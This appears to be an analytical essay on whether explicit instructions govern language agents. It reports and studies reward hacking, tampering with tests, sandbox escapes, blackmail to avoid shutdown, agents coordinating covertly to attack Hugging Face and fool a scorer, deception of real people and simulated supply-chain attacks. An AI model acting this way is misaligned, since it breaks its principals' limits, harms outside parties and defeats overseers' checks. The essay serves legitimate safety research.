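Suppose engineers train the storage model on simulated accounts, and every prompt includes the sentence "never delete audit files". An attempt that follows this rule scores 0.6. An attempt that deletes the audit files lowers the bill further, so it scores 0.7 if the scoring program doesn't detect the deletion and 0 if it does. If the probability of detection is *q*, breaking the rule has an expected score of 0.7(1 − *q*), which is greater than 0.6 when *q* is below 1/7, or about 14%.

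If the program detects violations less often than that, training will on average strengthen the forbidden behaviour. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 of breaking the rule, and each round of training multiplies those odds by 1.05. After 100 rounds the odds are about 1.33 to 1, so the model deletes audit files in 57% of attempts even though every prompt forbade it. The model may interpret the prohibition correctly and still break it, because it has also learned that doing so earns more reward.

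Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that language agents "bypass" reward misspecification because nobody encodes their objectives in a mathematical function. That is true of the goal in the prompt, but training still uses such a function to shape the weights. The model follows instructions because it was trained to, and a score that reliably penalised deleting audit files would have made the sentence in the prompt more effective. Clearly worded goals work as well as they do today partly because developers have put so much effort into rewarding models for following them.

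### Where rival aims come from

At least seven sources can give an agent an aim that competes with its principals' intentions. They affect the policy through the goal text, the context or the weights.

| Source | Where it enters | Possible aim in the storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Text from pre-training | Weights | Throw out anything old, as in articles about decluttering |
| Later training on feedback and results | Weights | Lower the bill by any route the scorer misses |
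| The developer's standing instructions | Goal text | Finish without bothering the user |
| The user's instruction | Goal text | Meet Friday's target despite the developer's rules |
| Text from outsiders | Context | Keep one customer's files for ever |
| The agent's own reasoning | Context | Remove whatever stands between it and the target |
| What it learns in use | Context, or weights if these keep changing | Treat any file unopened for three years as old |

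These sources of an agent's goals affect one another. An agent's reasoning rarely produces a goal from nothing, because it draws on concepts and tendencies from training. A sentence in a file is also more likely to hijack an agent if training has made it follow instructions readily.

An administrator can read an agent's instructions and notes and delete a bad one, but she can't remove a tendency to cut corners from the model's weights in the same way.

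Only some of the tendencies in a model's weights are goals in a strong sense. Ngo and colleagues say that a model plans towards an internally represented goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans would lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to choose plans for the outcomes it favours. A storage agent that had only learned a habit of deleting large folders wouldn't meet this definition, and its habit would probably lapse in an account arranged differently from the ones it trained on. An agent that planned for a low bill might be indistinguishable from it until the company protected a folder of audit files. The planning agent would then look for another way to delete the files, such as moving them out of the folder first.

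### The assumptions of 2023

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave two reasons for doubting that the model in a language agent would work against the agent's stated goal. The model isn't told that its outputs drive an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs. Both reasons need re-examining now that developers train models on agent tasks.

The first was never very secure. Ngo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about matters such as its own architecture and training. They say their main concern is whether a model uses such knowledge unprompted when choosing an action, which isn't the same as answering questions about it. But a model that has spent much of its training listing files, running commands and receiving scores for the results has had a lot of practice in situations like the ones it will meet at work,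 so it no longer makes sense to rely on its not knowing that its outputs have effects.

The second assumption still holds for many agents, but fixed weights also preserve any tendency that reward has already left in them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argued that the model has "no incentive to answer prompts misleadingly". That was at least arguable for a model trained only to predict text and please people in short chats. But outcome-based reinforcement learning creates something like an incentive to mislead wherever a misleading answer scores better than an honest one.

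A reader commenting on their paper worried that language agents would be less competent than people because they would have only written beliefs and desires, while people also plan with ones stored in their brains. Training on agent tasks partly removes that handicap by giving the agent practical know-how that nobody wrote down, but it can also give the agent unwritten aims. The Smallville agents may have been easy to read largely because nobody had trained them to do anything difficult.

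### Training a model on tasks it can cheat

The most direct evidence on what reward can do to a capable agent comes from researchers at Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 real training environments they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking, meaning that the model could get a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. They consider this a plausible stand-in for what a normal training run might look like if Anthropic hadn't worked hard to prevent and detect cheating.

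The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat on its training tasks and then did much worse things elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

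Two attacks that Hacker-Opus made in simulations are hard to blame on vague instructions. In one simulation, the prompt said that the model had access to the real internet and that no target outside the test was in scope. Hacker-Opus described another organisation's systems as real, then attacked them anyway. In the other simulation, it found notes in which a previous agent had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real, then attacked it to get the answer key.

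Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when the researchers removed the clear grader or the chance to gain reward by misbehaving. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Identifying an operative objective calls for this kind of test, which changes whether a grader is present. The result seems best summarised as "get a high score on this task, and otherwise behave normally". A company that tested the model only on tasks without a grader would have concluded that it was safe. Qi and colleagues say the model's misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural evaluations.

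The comparison with the earlier checkpoint shows that something in the extra training made the difference, but it doesn't by itself show that the cheating did. A lot of reinforcement learning on honest tasks might also have made the model more single-minded. Qi and colleagues cautiously call reward hacking "a plausible risk factor" behind recent security incidents.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) helps fill this gap by describing a simple open-source environment in which a model can learn to cheat. It independently reproduces the spread from cheating to broader misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Misalignment rose when the model learned to hack, and was lower when it was trained on versions of the environment that resisted hacking. These results are averages over four or five training runs per condition, and are fairly good evidence that the opportunity to cheat matters,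 not just the amount of training.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers can improve the score, but they can't find every flaw in thousands of tasks. In October 2025, two groups described an easier method called inoculation prompting, which keeps the flawed training data and changes the instruction that goes with it. If the data contain cheating, developers ask for cheating in the training prompt, then remove that request when they use the model.

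Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. The model learned to do the same. When they added instructions to the training prompts to write code that passes the visible test and fails on anything else, the model cheated less after training and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four instructions they tried, it ended up better at the task than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. They think it still learned from those examples how to write valid code and follow instructions.

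The method also worked in three other settings. One model learned from restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance came with a high rating. Another learned arithmetic from conversations in which the user was always right, and a third learned to argue from persuasive but abusive Reddit replies. In each case, describing the unwanted pattern in the training prompt reduced it in the trained model. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come only from using different prompts in training and in use.

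The same experiments also tested whether a clear prompt can undo bad training. The researchers trained models normally, then explicitly instructed the finished models to behave well, for example by writing a general solution. In the programming task, every inoculation prompt worked better than this. In the arithmetic task, the best of seven warnings that the user might be wrong only slightly reduced the model's habit of agreeing with wrong answers. The models were small by current standards, and a model that follows instructions better might respond more to a warning. Still, this was a fair test of leaving the training alone and relying on the wording of the request, and that approach did badly.

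Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, show how selective the method can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics questions, written entirely in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompt instead included a sentence about capitals, the model still answered in Spanish but stopped using capitals.

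The researchers also trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which usually makes a model express malicious views on unrelated subjects. Inoculating the models by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompt nearly removed this effect, but they still wrote insecure code.

### Why a request changes the lesson

Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the bad behaviour less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. This kind of training reduces a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the example answer. As a rough illustration, suppose a model would give a cheating answer 1% of the time to an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time to a prompt that asks for cheating. The loss is about 4.6 for the ordinary prompt and 0.1 for the other. With the ordinary prompt, training has to make cheating much more likely after an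 ordinary request, and the easiest way to do that may be to make the model more likely to cheat in general. When the prompt asks for cheating, the model already usually complies, so training only has to make it slightly more obedient.

Two of their tests support this account. In one, a placebo sentence that resembled a working prompt but didn't mention insecure code had no effect on the broader misbehaviour. In the other, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. So the effect depends on what the words mean to the model. The effect also fits Anthropic's persona selection view, since a model that cheats because it was asked to is less likely to take on the character of someone who cheats unasked.

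This partly supports the case for stating goals in words. The original argument was that you can tell an agent what you want without finding a formula for it. Inoculation extends this to training, where engineers can describe what a flawed formula actually rewards and so limit what the model learns from it. Wichers and colleagues describe this as changing the instructions to match the score when it's too hard to change the score to match the task. Engineers couldn't do this with the robot arm that flipped the Lego brick, because it couldn't take written instructions.

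But this evidence supports using language as a tool in training, and it also implies that reward shapes what the agent will do later. Inoculating the agent would be unnecessary if the prompt alone determined its goal.

Wichers and Tan used supervised training on fixed examples. *Shallow Beliefs* tests inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning, which is more relevant to current agents, and the prompts still reduced the misalignment. Training the model beforehand on invented documents, to implant a belief that might protect it in the same way, did not reduce it, even though behavioural tests suggested that the model had absorbed the belief. The documents also made the model more misaligned before it had learned any hacks, mainly on a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. Words in training evidently matter, but their effect depends on what they say and where they appear, and a model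 can pass a test of its beliefs without those beliefs governing what it learns next.

### Where inoculation runs out

To protect a model by asking for a bad behaviour during training, engineers have to know which behaviour to ask for. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five comparisons. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to elicit the behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests, and that they are weak for traits a prompt can't easily produce. The storage engineers can write "you may delete audit files" only if they have noticed that the scorer misses such deletions. An administrator's instruction leaves out limits for the same reason, because the person writing it hasn't foreseen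 the need for them.

Wording can matter more than it should. In the arithmetic experiment, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Some prompts may also bring back the bad behaviour after inoculation. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out the broader malice, although they had never used that sentence in training and it doesn't ask for malice. They describe this as mysterious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. If the storage engineers train with "cut the bill by any means", an administrator who happens to type something similar could trigger the behaviour that the inoculation was supposed to prevent.

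*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a related proposal, keeps the description in use instead of removing it. It labels training examples with the kind of evaluation they will receive, so that a model can learn how its behaviour should differ between weak and strong checking. The storage agent might train under the label "scored only on the bill", then work under the label "an auditor will examine every deletion". The evidence so far comes from two intentionally small experiments. It is also unclear how such an agent would behave if it realised that no auditor would check its work.

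### Bending the instruction

Hacker-Opus sometimes acted against a plain instruction, but an agent can also keep its principals' words and reinterpret them, through the motivated reasoning Pachocki warns about. In the policy formula, the goal text stays the same while the weights change how the model interprets it. The skill with language that helps the model see that a flipped brick isn't a stacked one also helps it find a convenient reading of "protect our records".

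If a model convinces itself during training that the developers must have wanted a hack, its reasoning may work like an inoculation prompt, though this is only speculation. That might keep the model from learning to be malicious in general, but training would also reward the habit of deciding that convenient acts are authorised.

Pachocki doesn't think training must make matters worse with each generation. He says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol because of advances OpenAI had worked on for a long time, but his essay gives no measurements and he is describing his own company's product. A storage company can make it harder for an agent to interpret its instructions in a convenient way by naming the protected folders instead of asking it to look after the company's records. How much this helps depends on whether training has left the agent willing to obey a limit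 it clearly recognizes.

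## How agents behave under explicit instructions

Researchers have tested real agents by stating a limit plainly, then giving the agent a reason to break it. An obedient agent keeps to the limit and reports that it couldn't finish the job.

An agent that breaks an explicit limit may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and pursued a competing objective. The instructions may also be incomplete. If an agent told never to delete audit files moves them to a cheap server that soon loses them, it has followed the wording, and the fault is partly that nobody told it to keep the files safe. It can be hard to tell which explanation is right, but the details of what the agent did often favour one.

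### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Programmers check their work with tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two public collections and alters the tests so that they contradict the written description. One version changes a single expected answer, so that, for example, a function that should return 4 has to return 5. The other keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different answer for the same input. An agent can pass only by departing from the description, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate.

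The collection has 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter puzzles, each in both versions. In the main runs, the instructions told the agent to follow the description, to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not to shape its code to fit them. They also prohibited modifying the tests, in capital letters. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the project tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

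On the project tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models more often obeyed the sentence in capitals by leaving the tests alone, but violated the rest of the instruction by writing code that recognised a particular test, or that counted how often it had run and changed its answer accordingly.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the wording and the scaffold. The table gives cheating rates on the tasks with contradictory tests.

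| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser wording to strictest | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Looser wording to strictest | Puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Looser wording to strict | Projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Looser wording to strict | Projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Strict wording, plus a way to hand the task back | Projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
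| Strict wording, plus a way to hand the task back | Projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest wording asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests. It could not do both, so an agent that gamed the tests was still obeying one of the two instructions. But removing the request to pass the tests left both models cheating on more than 85% of the puzzles. The strictest wording, which told them to stop and not to tailor their code to the tests, reduced cheating much more. The wording had no significant effect on how many of the original, unaltered puzzles they solved.

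On the larger project tasks, strict wording helped much less. One reason may be that the agents had no good way to obey it. The instructions told them to stop if the tests were wrong, but the scaffold made them continue for a fixed number of turns and kept reporting that they had failed. When agents could flag a task for a person and end the run, GPT-5's cheating fell by five sixths. Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less, so the lack of a way to stop doesn't fully explain the cheating.

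Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognised the tests.

Some of these failures could be misunderstandings. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to fit a wrong test and justified this as keeping older programs working. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task. But merely misreading the description would give a model no reason to write code that counts its own calls, so such code is good evidence of a rival objective of making the tests pass. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating either, since models cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks.

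These are 2025 models, and the situation is contrived because every task contained a planted contradiction. How much the rates matter to a company depends on how often its instructions are impossible to follow. If 2% of its jobs had such instructions, and its agent broke a rule in 54% of those jobs and in no others, it would see about 11 breaches per 1,000 jobs. That would fall to about 2 if letting the agent hand back the job cut the rate to 9%. Agents do far better in more ordinary conditions. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested nearly always kept to stated limits, but most of those agents could finish the task without breaking any.

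### A chance to blackmail

In its 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave models the chance to do something much worse than cheat on a programming test. In the best-known scenario, a model handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the messages that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can let the shutdown go ahead or threaten to expose him.

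*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from an Anthropic study in which models from every major developer tested were sometimes willing to take actions such as blackmail. Anthropic attributes the blackmail, and corporate espionage in other scenarios, to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error.

Nobody had told the model not to blackmail anyone, a limit that an employer would hardly think to state. When Anthropic ran versions with instructions that explicitly prohibited the harmful conduct, it became less common but did not stop. An unstated limit can't explain the remaining cases, and it is hard to see how a model could misunderstand such a rule.

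The rival objective is less clear. The model may have acted to avoid being shut down or to complete its assigned work. The scene also resembles a thriller, with a secret and a deadline, and a model that has learned characters from human writing may have played the part the scene suggested. Blackmail would harm the company whatever the cause, but if the story prompted it, an agent that deals with ordinary email might almost never do it. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use, with its own models or anyone else's. The study therefore shows that a written prohibition can fail under pressure, but gives little idea of how often this happens in real use.

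### What the agents were asked to do in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as staged, because the agents attacked a real company and nobody had planned it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions clearly limited the agents to that flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other route. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

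Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that agents can't exploit 30% to 40% of its targets in the specified way. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. On 8 July, some of them began leaving messages in a service that they were supposed to use only for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They also got onto the internet and found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack that compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI didn't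 connect the attack with its agents until 20 July.

The setting was unusual, though the consequences were real. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure what the models could do.

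### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models had been looking for answers that would let them pass the evaluation and may not have thought of this as cheating. A Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

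METR reports that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't submit it, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to make a fake solution look genuine, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked.

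The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR concludes that the attack was mainly about the scorer. That seems the better reading because many of the agents already believed that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. But the two motives overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

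The evidence has other weaknesses. There were about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, and METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misrepresented something. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report, although METR says this didn't affect its main conclusions.

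### Knowing the limit and breaking it

The agents fairly clearly understood that they were out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

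This rules out misunderstanding as the main explanation, at least for the agents whose reasoning METR examined on this point. A lack of stated limits doesn't explain much either, because the instructions restricted the method and the agents spent days looking for a way to hide that they had ignored the restriction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which understates the problem. The agents wanted the scorer to pass them, and they treated the instruction as a condition that the scorer would check.

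But a wish for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Hacker-Opus, the model that Anthropic trained to cheat, showed no sign of seeking reward beyond its current task. Many of the July agents shared discoveries that were of no use to themselves, and some ruined their own chances so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent with a large budget left agreed, under pressure from others, to end its run early for such an experiment. It gave up less than it seems, because by then it thought it would probably fail its own task. METR classified 21 of the 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as showing a wish to help other agents.

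OpenAI thinks this cooperation began as a side effect of training models to work together through an official tool. The messages also worked somewhat like prompt injection, since they came from other agents that had no authority to change anyone's task. METR suggests that some agents may have taken the requests in them as instructions. In its sample of 100, however, only 25 agents joined partly because another agent had assigned them work or as part of a division of labour. The others seem to have needed little more than to see other agents taking part.

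That influence was very strong. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, but they can't all be counted as obedient, because many had tasks they could solve and many never found the board. The 533 are a better guide to what an agent does when it has both a motive and an opportunity.

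A few agents held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and took no part in it. Another had the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and refrained for ethical reasons, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. METR searched all the records for agents that thought of alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. One of them read its instructions very literally and reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, even though it was ignoring the rest of those instructions.

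### The rule about people

METR describes a case that supports Pachocki's observation that the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people. One agent found it could send email from a system that other agents had broken into, and it considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It noted that this might count as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information, and asked the other agents to approve or veto the email. One of them vetoed it, and the agent dropped the idea.

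The agents' behavior was odd, because an honest email asking for permission would have been among the least harmful actions proposed that week. They apparently had a rule against anything that fit the familiar description "social engineering", and applied it to the email even though the reason for the rule was weak there. They didn't apply the same reasoning to the break-in itself.

The boundary was also narrower than it sounds. Agents put dull, misleading labels on harmful material they submitted to Hugging Face, apparently to avoid attracting attention. Anyone at the company who read those labels would have been deceived, even without being contacted directly. So METR's evidence supports the claim that at least one group of agents refused an act they recognised as social engineering, which is somewhat weaker than Pachocki's claim.

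The agents' refusal is relevant to Carlsmith's hope that agents can be safe if they firmly refuse certain kinds of action. It is encouraging that they kept refusing in the middle of an attack, under strong pressure to make progress. But they refused only the action they recognised, which left the kind of gap Carlsmith expects.

### What clearer instructions might have done

The hundredfold drop in break-ins that Gertler and colleagues relay comes from comparing two set-ups. One used the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models in tests. The other was its full Codex product, whose standing instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm.

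The experiment changed the instructions and the scaffold together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The improvement may come largely from the wording, as it did for GPT-5 on the puzzles in *ImpossibleBench*, or from a scaffold that resembles the ones used in training. OpenAI says only that the rate "can" fall this far. Testing the same model with each change alone would be a simple way to find out.

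OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before the scaffold carries them out. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tried. This protection doesn't depend on the first agent following any instruction.

OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to use the message board as their tasks got harder and as they spent longer reasoning. Persistence is normally useful in an agent, and OpenAI has worked to increase it. For example, an administrator wants her agent to keep trying when a file won't open the first time. She also wants it to give up at some point, but an instruction to finish the job doesn't specify when.

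### Doing exactly what the instruction says

OpenAI's review of its training runs found two cases unrelated to hacking exercises. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular date and hour as its "updated" time. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine it was running on, gained full control of it, and changed the time.

In this case the agent did exactly what it was told to do. Whoever wrote the instruction hadn't thought to say that the agent should use the site as an ordinary user would, and that omission is enough to explain the behavior without assuming a rival objective. The training program then rewarded the result, which may have turned a gap in one instruction into a lasting tendency.

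In the other case, in May, an agent without internet access was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on documents stored online. It tried to break through the restriction and failed. Very few offices ask an agent to break into software, but an agent that tries to get past restrictions to reach a missing document could cause trouble in any office. These cases make it harder to argue that the July incident happened only because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task. But OpenAI found them by searching millions of runs for bad behaviour, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

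### A boundary with a gap in it

In another incident that July, the instructions had only partly described a boundary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks, where an agent has to reach a protected piece of data. While AISI was comparing an old network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, some of the agents went outside the simulation and acted against real systems and people.

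Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes two of them to Sol. If all 19 came from the same 122 runs, the agents stayed inside the boundary in at least 103 of those runs, even under these conditions.

The instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI had connected the agents to the open internet so they could download tools, but hadn't told them what else they were allowed to do there. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to what happened. Of the three big incidents and studies of attacks, this is the most plausible case of an unstated limit, because an agent could reasonably have been unsure whether a given use of the internet was allowed.

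It doesn't excuse all of the conduct, however. In a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI says that some of the routes an agent found "involved trying to deceive real people", although nobody had instructed it to. An agent can infer that deception is unwelcome without a rule about internet use. The boundary that Pachocki describes at Hugging Face evidently doesn't hold for every model in every test.

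AISI had made the tasks hard, and set-up errors sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, which fits both *ImpossibleBench* and the Hugging Face incident. But it also found agents behaving this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Neither the difficulty nor the lack of instructions about the internet fully explains those runs. A tendency to take any promising route, permitted or not, would explain them better.

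### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and presented it as much better behaved than Sol, saying that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. In one of these evaluations, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

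UK AISI got nearly the opposite result when it tested whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software or a supplier that the target relies on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the systems it affected were outside the task. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). All the attacks were simulated, and AISI used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

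Skill may explain part of the difference. A model's rate of completed attacks is the rate at which it tries multiplied by the rate at which its attempts succeed. If both models tried in 40% of runs, they would be equally inclined to break the rules, but Astra would reach 29.2% by succeeding in 73% of its attempts and Sol would reach 6.3% by succeeding in about 16%. Completed attacks are what matter to a targeted company, but finding out whether Astra is more inclined to break the rules would require counting attempts separately.

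Skill doesn't explain the gap between 0% in OpenAI's test and 29.2% in AISI's. Astra probably faced different temptations in the two tests, and a model can learn to resist one kind without learning the general rule. OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The corrections clarify which evaluations OpenAI built after training, and how one with a planted temptation relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". If the training included situations like those in OpenAI's evaluation, the 0% result would be weaker evidence about new situations, such as AISI's.

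AISI's test has limits too. An agent may suspect that it is in a simulation, and then break rules it would otherwise follow, or behave better because it expects someone to check. AISI also turned off the filters, which might have stopped many of the attacks in the released product. Astra completed no such attack in about 70% of runs. The result is strong evidence that Astra can go beyond the scope of its task, but weak evidence of how often paying customers would see this happen.

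Astra's attacks in AISI's test are hard to explain with a single cause. The targets were out of scope, so the agent wasn't simply using its initiative in the absence of a stated limit. Socket reports that in outside evaluations Astra created fake identities during simulated attacks on maintainers of open-source software. An agent that misunderstood its scope could attack the wrong system, but it would have less reason to disguise who it was. The disguise suggests a rival objective, most likely completing the task by whatever route works.

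OpenAI has since found a similar weakness in Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026, it shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The report doesn't give a failure rate or the model's instructions, so it is unclear whether the model broke stated or unstated limits. The report does suggest that OpenAI could not rely on Astra's better results carrying over to the next version.

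## Whether an agent's goal and plan can be read from its text

A company that can't rely on its agent to stay within a limit would at least like some warning before the agent breaks it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents would provide this warning, because people can read an agent's goal and plan in its memory. But today's agents work with at least three kinds of text, which differ a lot in how closely they constrain what the agent does.

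### The goal file, the plan and the chain of thought

The goal file contains what a principal wrote, such as "clear out the old backups to bring the bill down, and never delete audit files". The plan lists the steps towards that goal: find the backups, check their expiry dates, and delete the expired ones. The chain of thought is what the model writes while it decides what to do next, such as "nobody has opened this file since 2021, so it can go".

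| Text | Who writes it | What connects it to the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal file | A principal | The scaffold puts it in the context, and training has taught the model to follow such text |
| Plan | The model, or sometimes a person | The same, unless the scaffold itself runs the steps |
| Chain of thought | The model, just before it acts | The model works out its next action partly from this text |

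Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent's architecture makes each stored sentence play its assigned role, so a sentence stored as a goal functions as one. The program decides which sentences the model receives as goals, but it can't control how much weight the model gives them. When Menon and colleagues edited an agent's goal partway through a task, two of the models they tested kept pursuing the old one, so anyone reading the stored goal would have been wrong about what those agents were doing.

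The goal file is still the best record of what the principal asked for, and a company investigating a lost archive should check it first. But finding out what objective the agent is actually pursuing requires behavioural tests. Some of an agent's memory is also unreadable, such as the encrypted item in Codex's condensed history.

### Plans that advise and plans that bind

Many programming scaffolds give the agent a standard plan for repairing software: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, then check the fix. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such plans "advisory" because nothing enforces them. They examined 21,120 runs in which four models were given the standard plan, no plan, or one of several altered plans.

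GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped or reordered the plan's steps but rarely added new ones. Devstral-small mostly worked in the standard order even without a plan. When the researchers told it to write the reproducing test after the fix, it still tended to write the test first. Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps helped all four models solve more problems but clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3.

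Someone who used the reordered plan to predict what Devstral-small did next would have been wrong, because the model's habits from training outweighed the plan. These departures from the plan weren't misbehaviour, and some were probably sensible.

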